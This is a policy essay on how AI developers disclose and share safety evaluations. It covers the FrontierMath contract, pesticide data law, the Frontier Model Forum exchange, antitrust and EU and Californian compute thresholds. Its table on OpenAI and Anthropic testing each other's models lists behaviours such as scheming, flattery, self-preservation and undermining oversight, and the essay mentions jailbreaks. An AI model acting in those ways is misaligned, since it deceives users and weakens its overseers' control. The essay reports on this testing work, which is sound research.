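The case for keeping a result confidential is weaker when the result would be embarrassing but would not help a rival. Even so, a contract can keep almost anything confidential, including a test score or the name of whoever paid for the test. A developer that gives an evaluator early access to a model can demand the right to approve publication in return. If ten developers have that right and four block bad results, readers see six good results and may conclude that the whole industry is safe. An evaluator can prevent this by insisting, before the test begins, that it will publish everything it finds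 except agreed secrets.

### The FrontierMath contract

In January 2025, the terms of one such contract became publicly controversial. In November 2024, Epoch AI had announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, without naming its funder. In December, OpenAI reported that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Around that time, Epoch AI revealed that OpenAI had paid for the work but did not yet explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

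Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 problems, which Epoch AI would withhold. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement.

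Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know these details. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and Epoch AI admitted it should have done so more systematically. It added, in a reply quoted in the online post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that it should have made openness with contributors a non-negotiable condition.

OpenAI had also promised not to train its models on the problems, but The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that this agreement was only verbal. Outsiders had to rely on that promise, even though Epoch AI needed written permission to share the problems.

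OpenAI staff said they had not used the problems to develop o3, and no public evidence contradicts them. But a developer with access to a test can benefit from it without training on it, for example by choosing the version of its model that scores best. Outsiders could not rule this out, which made an impressive score less convincing.

The 50 withheld solutions were meant as an independent check, but Epoch AI was still finalising that set when it published its explanation. The set is also fairly small. If a model's true success rate is 25%, its score on 50 problems has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points from chance alone. The check could therefore reveal heavy training on the other 250 problems but would probably miss slight tuning.

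By Coase's standard, the bargain itself succeeded because OpenAI got a difficult test and Epoch AI, which had approached several possible funders, got the money to create it. Much of the burden fell on people who had no part in the negotiations, including the mathematicians, rival developers and anyone trying to interpret o3's score.

Afterwards, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. OpenAI also commissioned harder problems. These changes make scores easier to judge, but OpenAI kept ownership of the original problems.

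It would be better if no company owned a test of its own models, but then someone else might have to pay. Suppose a test costs 7 to write, and a developer values it at 10 if it can see the answers and at 4 if it cannot. The developer will pay the full cost of a test whose answers it can see, but a test with hidden answers needs another 3, perhaps from other developers or a charitable foundation. At little expense, a test writer can at least get a written promise not to train on the test, name the funder at the start, and finish the withheld set before anyone announces a score.

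### Why stronger rights may not help the test writer

A law could give test writers stronger rights over their work, but they might still earn too little. *Market Design for AI* (Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani, 2026) studies a similar problem among people whose writing or art AI companies use as training data. In the paper's model, many creators sell overlapping information to a single AI company, which sets the price. If the company can take the work for free, nobody produces any. Even with full property rights and no bargaining costs, the combined quality of their work is only half of what would be best for society.

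Farboodi and colleagues blame the company's power to set prices and the fact that each creator who sells also gives away part of what the others have to offer.

Two people who write similar biology tests would face the same difficulty. If either test alone is worth 10 to a developer but the pair is worth only 12, the second test adds 2. The developer can threaten to buy only the other author's test, and so pay each author little more than 2. An author who expects this may decide not to spend 5 writing a test.

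The result is exactly one half however much the creators' work overlaps, which suggests that the buyer's power over prices matters more than the overlap. The paper describes parts of its analysis as preliminary, and it studies training data rather than tests, which several developers might want to buy. But it gives a good reason not to assume that better legal protection will produce better tests. It proposes that creators sell through an intermediary, which would stop a buyer from playing them off against each other. If the intermediary could also grant all the permissions a buyer needed, it would help prevent an anticommons.

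### Paying for a rival's safety tests

Under American pesticide law, companies have a right to be paid when others use their safety data, but after a time they can't stop others from using it.

To sell a pesticide, a company must register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and support its application with safety tests. A competitor selling a product with the same active ingredient could repeat the tests, but that would waste money and reveal little new. The U.S. Code's *Registration of pesticides* instead lets the competitor rely on the first company's data under conditions that change over time.

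For the first ten years after EPA registers a new active ingredient, competitors need the first company's permission to rely on its data. The company can gain up to three more years by registering the pesticide for enough minor uses, such as small crops. After that period, competitors may rely on the data without permission, but they must offer compensation until 15 years after the company submitted it. From then on, the data is free to use.

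If a company submits its tests in 2018 and EPA registers the pesticide in 2020, the company can refuse to let competitors use the tests until 2030. Until 2033, competitors that use them have to offer payment.

If the two companies cannot agree on a price or a way to settle it within 90 days, either can ask for binding arbitration. A competitor that refuses to take part loses its registration, and a data owner that refuses loses its right to payment. EPA does not wait for the price to be settled before it registers the competitor's product, so the data owner cannot use the negotiations to delay the registration. EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual* (2021) explains that the agency stays out of these disputes.

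This arrangement largely avoids Arrow's paradox. The competitor can cite all the relevant data in EPA's files and have the agency consider it, without first getting a copy from its rival. The competitor knows roughly what citing the data is worth, because the alternative is to pay for its own tests.

Companies can still disagree about the price. If tests cost $20 million, a competitor might offer half the cost, while the company that paid for them might demand a share of the profits the competitor makes by entering the market sooner. The lower court in the Monsanto case complained that the law gave arbitrators no guidance on how to choose.

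Monsanto, a chemical company, had spent more than $23.6 million on its health, safety and environmental data. It argued that the government was taking its property by letting competitors rely on the data and by disclosing some of it to the public. The lower court agreed, saying that the law gave competitors "a free ride at Monsanto's expense".

In 1984 the U.S. Supreme Court held that trade secrets could be property under the Constitution, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. Whether the government had taken Monsanto's data depended on what it had promised when the company submitted it:

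| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then promised | Whether use or disclosure was a taking |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No express promise of confidentiality | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Confidentiality and exclusive use for trade secrets | Possibly, if arbitration did not fully compensate Monsanto |
| From 1 October 1978 | Only the limited protection described above | No |

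For data from the last period, Monsanto knew the terms and accepted them in exchange for the right to sell pesticides. The Court also noted that the company kept expanding its research after the 1978 changes. This is some evidence that limited rights can preserve the incentive to run tests, although it covers only one company over a few years.

An American government that wants AI developers' records should therefore state from the start who could see them. If it promised secrecy and later published the records, it might have to compensate the developers. The ruling offers less support for demanding records from a developer that needs no licence to sell its model, because that developer would receive nothing comparable to a pesticide registration in return.

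Pesticide law also separates public scrutiny from commercial use. Since 1978, people who qualify have been able to obtain health and safety data from EPA, but the agency may not give it to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the data owner's consent. A competitor still cannot rely on the data to register a product unless it meets the conditions. This separation would be hard to copy for AI tests, because a developer that reads about a rival's testing method can use it privately without applying to anyone.

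EPA's rules for additional tests may be more useful. When EPA needs new data on a pesticide already on the market, it notifies every company with a registration for it. The companies can share the cost, and each one that pays can rely on the results. A company that does nothing can lose its registration, so nobody gains by waiting for the others to pay. If a regulator required four AI developers to have a test for some danger, they could likewise create one together, and each pay a quarter of the cost instead of all of it.

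Sharing data the way chemical companies do would work for AI test items and methods but not for most results. Two companies can sell the same chemical, so one set of toxicity tests serves both, but one developer's score on a biology evaluation is little evidence about another developer's model. Compute-use records suit this arrangement even less, since no developer needs a rival's compute total to get its own model approved.

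The time limits would also have to be far shorter. Pesticides take 14 to 22 years to develop, whereas developers replace their AI models within months, so ten years of exclusivity would outlast any AI test's usefulness. A toxicity study remains just as useful however many applicants rely on it, but AI test items can leak or become less useful with reuse, so later users would have to help pay for new ones.

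The comparison with Monsanto's industry fits best for a developer and the companies that build on its model. That industry includes formulators, which buy an active ingredient and mix it into a finished product. A company that buys access to a model and turns it into a medical assistant is in much the same position. It could pay to rely on the developer's danger tests instead of repeating them, provided it had not changed the model or removed safeguards in ways that made the old results invalid.

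## Setting up an exchange between developers

Pesticide companies rely on each other's safety data because a statute sets the terms. AI developers have no such statute, so those that want to exchange records have to write a contract. The contract must set out who can join, what they share, what recipients may do with it, how they keep it confidential, who runs the exchange, and what happens to a member that receives data without sharing its own.

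The main working example is an agreement that all members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed in March 2025.

### Members

Only member companies could take part at first, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. That excluded xAI, Mistral and every Chinese developer, even though a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) often works on several companies' models.

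Suppose that each developer independently finds 40% of the serious flaws that affect everyone's models. Two developers that pool their findings would know of 64% of the flaws, and six would know of 95%. A seventh member would bring the total to 97%, a gain of two percentage points for the existing six and 57 for the newcomer. The six therefore have little selfish reason to admit a seventh, especially since another member increases the risk of a leak. The public has a much stronger reason to want the seventh company admitted, because people use its models too.

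A newcomer that looked for different kinds of flaws would contribute more than this example suggests. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum announced plans in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

### Covered information

The agreement covers three categories of information:

| Category | Examples | Where a developer would find it |
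|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data, other ways around safeguards | Test methods and logs |
| Threats | Likely attackers, their methods, signs of an intrusion | Security records |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, acting autonomously | Results of danger tests |

The list fits the prediction that information about flaws in safeguards would be the easiest thing for rivals to share. It leaves out ordinary ability scores, which mostly matter to customers, and compute-use records.

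A compute figure would sometimes be useful in the exchange. If a developer reported that a dangerous ability had appeared in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the others would know roughly when to start testing their own models for it. But they would also learn how efficiently the developer trains. A range, such as "between 5×10^25 and 2×10^26 FLOP", could give them most of the safety benefit.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defends the narrow scope, arguing that a short list brings together the teams that work on a problem, while a vague one sends them large amounts of material they cannot use.

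### Permitted uses and confidentiality

Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards, detecting intruders and planning for incidents. A member that learns of a new jailbreak can train its model to resist it, but may not use the report to improve the model's coding ability.

The limit is easier to apply to a jailbreak than to a capability of concern. An engineer who reads that a rival's model found a new way into a secure network learns that this is possible and cannot forget it when planning the next product. One permitted use, generating artificial training data to close known safety gaps, could also improve a model's abilities. A company could reduce the risk by giving reports only to its safety staff and recording who opened them, but the other members would still have to trust it to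 enforce its own rule.

Confidentiality has to protect members from the legal consequences of sharing as well as from their rivals. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will hold information back if sharing it exposes them to penalties, lawsuits or a duty to report to a regulator. That is probably true, but a developer should not be able to escape a legal duty by first telling its competitors about an accident. A regulator can avoid both problems by requiring developers to report accidents whether or not they have told other members. Sharing then makes no difference to a developer's legal position.

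### A neutral host

If every pair of companies signed a separate agreement, six companies would need 15 contracts and ten would need 45. With a central host, each company needs only one. The host can also remove names, check reports for trade secrets, and stop conversations that turn to prices or release dates.

The Forum hosts its own agreement. It is independent of any one member but not of the six members as a group. That is good enough for passing on jailbreaks, but less satisfactory when the Forum also tells the public how well the exchange works.

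After a year, the Forum reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. It said the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member companies and helped it develop test data for biological and cyber risks. Outsiders cannot check these claims, because the Forum has not published how many reports each member made or which faults it fixed. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, also notes that little is public about how the mechanism works.

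The Forum could publish the number of reports, the share that led to a fix and the typical time to a fix, without describing any jailbreaks. It could also publish how many members contributed reports, which would show whether all six did or, for example, five only received them.

### Getting members to contribute

The Forum has not published any minimum contribution or any penalty for contributing nothing. Older exchanges among cybersecurity companies suggest that the lack of such rules could be a problem.

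The American government has run a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing since 2016. Participants send and receive indicators of cyber attacks, such as the internet addresses that attackers use. In 2018 the news site Nextgov reported that only six organisations outside the federal government were contributing, out of about 190 that had signed up. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2024 that participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that the number of indicators shared dropped by 93%. Much of the drop came after one federal agency stopped contributing.

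Participants had legal protection when they shared data, but could also receive data without sharing any. Most only received it, so legal protection was evidently not enough to make them contribute.

An exchange can also waste its members' contributions. *Helping Hands* (Bouwman and colleagues, 2022) examines a volunteer exchange with more than 4,000 members that formed during the Covid-19 pandemic. The exchange mostly gathered information from existing industry sources. Its automatic quality check accepted only web addresses that enough established security tools already recognised as harmful, so it often rejected members' submissions. This kept false alarms low but filtered out some of the new information.

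Six AI developers are a much smaller group than either of these, so each would notice sooner if another contributed nothing. They can also reserve the most useful material for contributors. Suppose a member loses 2 units of value by contributing, and gains 1 from urgent warnings and 4 from detailed reports. If the host sends only the warnings to a member that doesn't contribute, that member avoids losing 2 but misses out on 4. This penalty gives members a reason to contribute without leaving anyone's customers exposed to an attack that the other members already know about.

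The host would have to judge contributions by whether other members used them. If it counted reports instead, a member could meet its quota by submitting a hundred trivial variations on an old jailbreak.

### Testing each other's models

Two developers can also trade without a host. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, and both published the results in August.

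| | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini |
| What the tests covered | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, invented facts, scheming | Flattery, help with misuse, self-preservation, undermining oversight |
| Main findings | The Claude models handled conflicting instructions well but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. They refused up to 70% of the questions in tests for invented facts. | o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much readier to help with harmful requests. |

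Each company gave the other access through its API and relaxed some outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Neither handed over its model, compute records or test sets, although the test questions had to pass through the other company's computers.

Neither company published what the work cost, but it took staff time at both, and each had to let a competitor announce its models' faults. In return, each learned how its models did on tests that its own staff had not designed. Such results are hard to buy, and they are useful because a developer's own tests tend to cover the problems its staff have already thought of.

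The results are a poor basis for ranking the two companies, because the companies ran different tests and each understood its own models better than the other's. The exercise also involved only released models, which a rival could largely have tested without permission. Developers would learn more, and risk more, by testing each other's models before release. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, proposed this in September 2026.

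A dispute from the same summer shows why permitted uses matter. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI's staff of breaking its terms of service before GPT-5's launch, but told *Wired* it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety tests. Testing could continue despite the dispute because the companies could treat it as a separate use.

### Catching companies that copy models

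Developers have found a stronger common interest in stopping others from copying their models. One way to copy a model is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Developers routinely distil their own models, but most forbid outsiders to use their models' answers to build a competitor.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In April, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had started sharing information about such attempts through the Frontier Model Forum.

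Developers have unusually good incentives to share signs that someone is copying their models. Reporting a suspicious payment card or pattern of questions reveals nothing to rivals about how the sender's own model works, and the recipient can immediately check the tip against its own accounts. Withholding the tip would also give the sender little advantage, because a copier that learned from a rival's model would soon be competing with both companies.

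Danger tests lack most of these features. Reporting a poor biology result exposes a fault in the developer's own product, while reporting a copier exposes someone else's misconduct. The exchange on copying is therefore little help in predicting whether the same companies would share their worst test results.

It also serves the members' profits more clearly than it serves safety. Customers may benefit from the cheaper models that copiers sell, although those models may lack the original's safeguards. Each company faces fairly little legal risk if it closes suspicious accounts on its own judgement, but if the three agree on a list of companies that none of them will serve, a court may treat the agreement as a boycott.

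### What American antitrust law allows

Antitrust law is meant to stop competitors from agreeing to compete less. American courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering their benefits. They judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. An exchange of information usually falls under the rule of reason, but a court may also treat it as evidence that the companies secretly agreed on prices or output.

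Developers can look to several laws and policies, none written for AI:

| Rule | What it offers | Its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor collaboration guidelines (2000) | Described how federal agencies judged joint projects, and generally left alone those whose members had at most 20% of a market | The agencies withdrew them in December 2024 |
| Policy statement on cybersecurity information (2014) | Says that properly designed sharing of technical threat data is unlikely to break the law | Does not cover prices, output or business plans |
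| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (2015) | Exempts companies that exchange signs of cyber attacks, or defences against them, for security purposes | Has needed repeated short extensions since it first lapsed in October 2025 |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act (1984, since extended) | Guarantees the rule of reason for joint research, and limits damages for ventures that notify the government | Excludes exchanges of cost, sales and price information that the research does not need |

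Developers could reduce the antitrust risk of joint testing by notifying the government. A company that loses an antitrust suit normally pays three times the harm it caused. If two developers notify the government within 90 days of agreeing to develop a biology test together, and later lose a suit over that work, they would pay only for the actual harm. For a $100 million injury, they would pay $100 million instead of $300 million.

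The 2015 Act fits AI less well. It would cover signs that someone is trying to steal a model, but not a model's score on a biology test. Whether it covers jailbreaks is arguable, because Congress had in mind attacks on computer systems, not users who get a chatbot to produce output it is meant to refuse.

According to *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), by the technology think tank ITIF, the Biden administration withdrew the 2000 guidelines, saying they had fallen behind the case law and relied partly on outdated policy statements. In February 2026, the two agencies asked for comments on possible new guidance. The withdrawal may matter less to frontier developers than to smaller companies, since the Forum's members would almost certainly have exceeded the 20% limit anyway.

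### Whether developers need an exemption

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety standards. In response, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning that it would keep new competitors out.

A legal analysis on Mondaq collects the views of other officials who thought an exemption unnecessary. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, who led the division under President Biden, said antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate safety and security work. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, stressed that AI companies are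 not exempt from existing laws.

Supporters of clearer rules reply that caution stops projects before anyone can see them. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that the main harm comes from companies narrowing, delaying or abandoning collaborations. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, wants guidance that covers safety testing, standards and some kinds of information sharing. In March 2026, Lawfare published a proposal for safe harbours (rules that shield defined conduct from liability) and for a statement that regulators would judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason.

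It is hard to measure how many projects legal uncertainty has prevented, if any, and lawyers have reason for caution because agency guidance does not bind private plaintiffs, who could still sue, as the analysis on Mondaq points out. But uncertainty evidently did not stop the Forum's members from signing their agreement three months after the old guidelines were withdrawn, or OpenAI and Anthropic from testing each other's models a few months later. The experience with cyber warnings also suggests that an exemption would do little to get companies to share information they have other reasons to hide.

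Developers can describe a planned exchange to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object on antitrust grounds, a process called a business review. In 2014 the department told CyberPoint, a security company, that it did not intend to challenge a planned platform for sharing information about cyber threats. Antitrust law is a fairly weak excuse for not sharing information about safety tests if a developer has never asked for such a review.

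### From test results to future plans

The legal risk depends heavily on the record. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court let an employee pursue a claim that oil companies had swapped salary data to hold down pay. The court looked at how current the data was, whether it identified particular companies, and whether the public could see it too. The same tests give a rough ranking for AI records:

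| Record that rivals might exchange | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and fixes | Low | Technical information, close to the cyber threats that the 2014 statement covers |
| Danger-test results for released models | Low to moderate | Mainly about safety, but they also describe a competing product |
| Combined compute total for past models | Low to moderate | Old, and hides each company's share if enough companies contribute |
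| One developer's past compute total | Moderate | Reveals something about its costs |
| Test results for unreleased models | Moderate to high | Can reveal what a rival will sell and when |
| Planned spending on chips or training | High | Lets companies match each other's expansion |
| Agreement on when to train or release | Very high | Directly limits what the companies produce |

The order is a judgement and not a legal rule. A court would also consider how concentrated the market is and what the companies did with the information. European competition law is similarly strict about future plans. Competitors can break it by telling each other how much they intend to produce, even if nobody proves an effect on prices.

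Most test results are relatively safe to share, but they can reveal when a model will be released. If a developer reports in March that its next model has passed its final biology test, rivals can guess that it will launch in spring. The host could hold the result until release, or share only the flaws a test found, without naming the model.

An old health-care policy is a useful guide for sharing compute totals. Until 2023, federal agencies generally did not challenge surveys of prices or wages if a third party ran them, the data was more than three months old, at least five providers contributed, and none supplied more than a quarter of any figure. If five AI developers used 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 units of compute, their total would fail the last condition because the first developer supplied 40% of it. The host could publish the median, 15, but that would be of little use to anyone who wanted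 to know what the largest developer was doing.

Agreements to slow down carry the most antitrust risk. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent even a verifiable pause that developers agreed on for safety reasons. One developer may decide on its own to stop training after reading a rival's alarming test result. But if both promise to stop, they have agreed to limit output, and the safety benefit may not be a sufficient defense in court. A government order to pause would avoid much of this difficulty, because the companies would be complying with the law rather than with a private agreement.

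### The proposed Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to do more than exchange warnings. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that they were discussing a standards body before Amodei's September essay. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

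*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a body, tentatively given that name, that the three companies plan to launch at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The launch date comes from a report in The Information that relied on unnamed sources. The body would write common rules for pre-release tests, incident reports, and deciding who qualifies as an outside auditor. The reported plans do not mention compute-use records.

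*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account by 李, adds that the founders had not decided whether the body would run tests itself, how it would divide that work with the government's testing centre, or what its membership rules would be. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to face evaluation in the first round, but could later if their models became capable enough.

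No launch had been publicly confirmed by early December 2026. Some of the same companies had taken on similar tasks under a separate, voluntary accord with the White House. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the accord's six signatories, which include Meta and Nvidia, agreed on 3 December to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

The founders are modeling the Standards Authority on FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokerage firms. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and approves its rules. The Standards Authority, by contrast, would have no government supervision, and its enforcement powers are still undecided. A developer could leave if it disliked a test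 result.

The companies originally wanted federal oversight, but the plan stalled when a draft White House order didn't get enough support within the administration. Oversight would also have helped with antitrust law, since American courts sometimes protect private rules that a government agency closely supervises. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) proposed supervised standards two years earlier, and its examples included FINRA and the body that sets reliability rules for North American power grids.

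An unsupervised body could still make its members' results easier to compare, for example by setting one definition of an incident or requiring each member to report how many attempts a model had at a test. But members would have less reason to adopt a standard that exposed their own worst results.

### Whether such bodies protect the largest companies

After Amodei called for mandatory audits and risk assessments on 30 November, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, raised the standard objection. He called the plan "regulatory capture" because large developers can absorb fixed costs that small ones cannot, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. A $5 million audit would cost 0.05% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 50% for one that earns $10 million.

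The large developers also have a commercial motive. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that many of these companies' safety concerns were sincere, but that the companies lack strong protection against competitors. The article, *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, cites a Mozilla estimate that the best open-weight models trail the leading closed American ones by only about four months. Rules that delayed the open models would therefore be very valuable to OpenAI and Anthropic.

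Supporters of regulation reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially when users can download them and remove the safeguards. This is a good reason not to exempt every small company, but it does not justify giving them all the same paperwork. A standards body could require its most expensive tests only for models with dangerous abilities, whoever made them, and charge fees in proportion to revenue. A start-up that adapts an existing model for accountants would then pay little, while one that released a model able to design a pathogen would have to complete all the tests.

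An exchange can favour its members even if it places no burden on outsiders. If six companies learn of a jailbreak in January and a seventh hears about it only after an attack in June, customers have a reason to prefer the six. The host can narrow this gap by sending urgent warnings to every affected developer, including non-members, and releasing the fixes once members have installed them. Outsiders should also have some say over the standards, because the founders would otherwise decide which of their competitors need testing.

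## Writing a legal duty to disclose

A law can require all competing developers to disclose and punish any that don't, whereas members of a private standards body can leave if they dislike its rules.

### What a penalty for silence does

In the reliability example, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a publishing cost of 30 points, only developers that scored above 60 published. Suppose a regulator now imposes a penalty worth F points on every developer that stays silent. A developer with the borderline score T gets T − 30 if it publishes and T/2 − F if it doesn't. The two are equal when

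T = 2 × (30 − F)

A penalty of 10 lowers the borderline from 60 to 40, and a penalty of 30 makes everyone publish. The penalty therefore needs to equal the cost of publishing, which is 30, if the regulator catches every silent developer. If it catches only half, the penalty has to be 60.

A law also lets each developer expect its rivals to publish. In the four-developer example, each developer lost 1 by publishing a record, whatever the others did, but each gained 5 if all four published. Any penalty above 1 for withholding a record would therefore lead all four to publish and leave each better off. This is why a developer can sincerely support a law that forces it to publish something it would never publish alone.

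Dario Amodei's call for compulsory audits and risk assessments fits this pattern. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he also said Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. A delay hurts a company less if its rivals have to wait too. Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, likewise argues in his post *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that only legislation can put independent monitors in every AI company.

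Developers gain so little from seeing each other's compute totals that they may be worse off as a group even if all of them disclose. This gives them reason to lobby against a legal duty to disclose those totals.

A legal duty to disclose creates some bad incentives. A developer just above the legal threshold may shrink its model to avoid the duty, and one well above it may report only what the law lists. How much this matters depends on how the law specifies who must report, what they must report, who receives the reports, how confidential the reports are, how they are checked, and what the penalty is for not complying.

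### Who has to report

The EU's AI Act uses training compute to help determine a developer's duties. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, meaning the large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against intruders.

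California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's legislature wrote a different test into the RAISE Act in 2025, but Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline* reported that the governor wanted to replace the bill's text with California's. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also follows California's model.

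Which of these laws apply to the hypothetical developer depends on how they count computation. The AI Act's recitals include all computation meant to improve a model before deployment, and list pre-training, synthetic data and fine-tuning as examples. SB 53 expressly counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run. Neither text specifies how to count attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning and the developer then discards. The Commission's guidelines count discarded samples of private synthetic data, which suggests that discarded attempts should count too. In the earlier example of ten attempts per task, the text used for training accounted for only 6 of every 26 operations.

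| What the developer counts | Total FLOP | EU line of 10^25 | California's line of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4.8×10^25 | Above | Below |
| Pre-training, and reinforcement learning without generating the attempts | 6.2×10^25 | Above | Below |
| Pre-training and all reinforcement learning | 1.08×10^26 | Above | Above |

The bottom row is the most natural reading of both laws. But the developer's lawyers would notice the reading in the middle row, which California's legislature could have ruled out with one more sentence. The 30% measurement error that the Commission tolerates doesn't affect whether the model exceeds 10^25, but it could put the model on either side of California's threshold.

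In the EU, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* says the notice must include the compute estimate and the method behind it. The hypothetical training run would pass the threshold of 10^25 FLOP on its 29th day. But the developer planned to use nearly five times that much compute, so the two-week period would probably start before the run did. The law firm Freshfields also advises that notice may be due before training ends.

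### Staying below the line

The hypothetical developer could get under California's threshold by cutting its reinforcement learning by about 14%. This would make its model slightly weaker but exempt the developer from the law entirely. A company in the middle of the field might find that attractive, but a leading one probably would not, because its next model is likely to need several times as much computation anyway.

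A developer could also avoid the duty through distillation, by training a very large model, keeping it inside the company, and selling a small one trained on its answers. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the EU closes this gap by adding the larger model's compute to the smaller one's when it decides whether a model is general-purpose. The 2025 version of New York's bill covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train.

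Training compute thresholds do not count computation after release. A developer can make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer before it answers, which adds nothing to the training total.

A drafter can use money as the trigger instead. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud prices and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The hypothetical model took about 117 million chip-hours to train. At $2 an hour, that is $233 million, well over the limit, but if the price fell below about 86 cents, an identical training run would no longer be covered. Unless someone adjusts it, a cost threshold exempts larger training runs as chips improve. It can also lead to disputes over which cloud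 price to use.

The EU leaves doubtful cases to the Commission's discretion. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, and a developer whose model exceeds that threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. The Commission can also change the threshold. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether the state should update its definitions.

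### What goes to officials and what goes to the public

The AI Act requires developers to document much more of their compute use than American law does. A developer must document the computation and time used in training, and the energy consumed, which it may estimate from the computation. It must also describe how it tested the model and what it found. The developer keeps this file and, on request, gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

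Companies that build on the model are entitled to the information they need to use it properly, including the number of parameters but not the compute total. The public gets a summary of the training content that gives the amount of text only in broad ranges. This protects developers fairly well, because neither group gets an exact figure for more than one of the three quantities in the training formula.

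The important document for evaluation data is the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to show they comply with the Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a report on each new model that poses systemic risk. The report contains the evaluation results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random selection stops the developer from choosing flattering examples, but five is a small sample. If a model behaved alarmingly in a tenth of its attempts, five samples would miss it 59% of the time, while 50 would almost certainly catch it.

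Meta refused to sign the code. It still has to obey the Act, but must find its own way of showing that it does.

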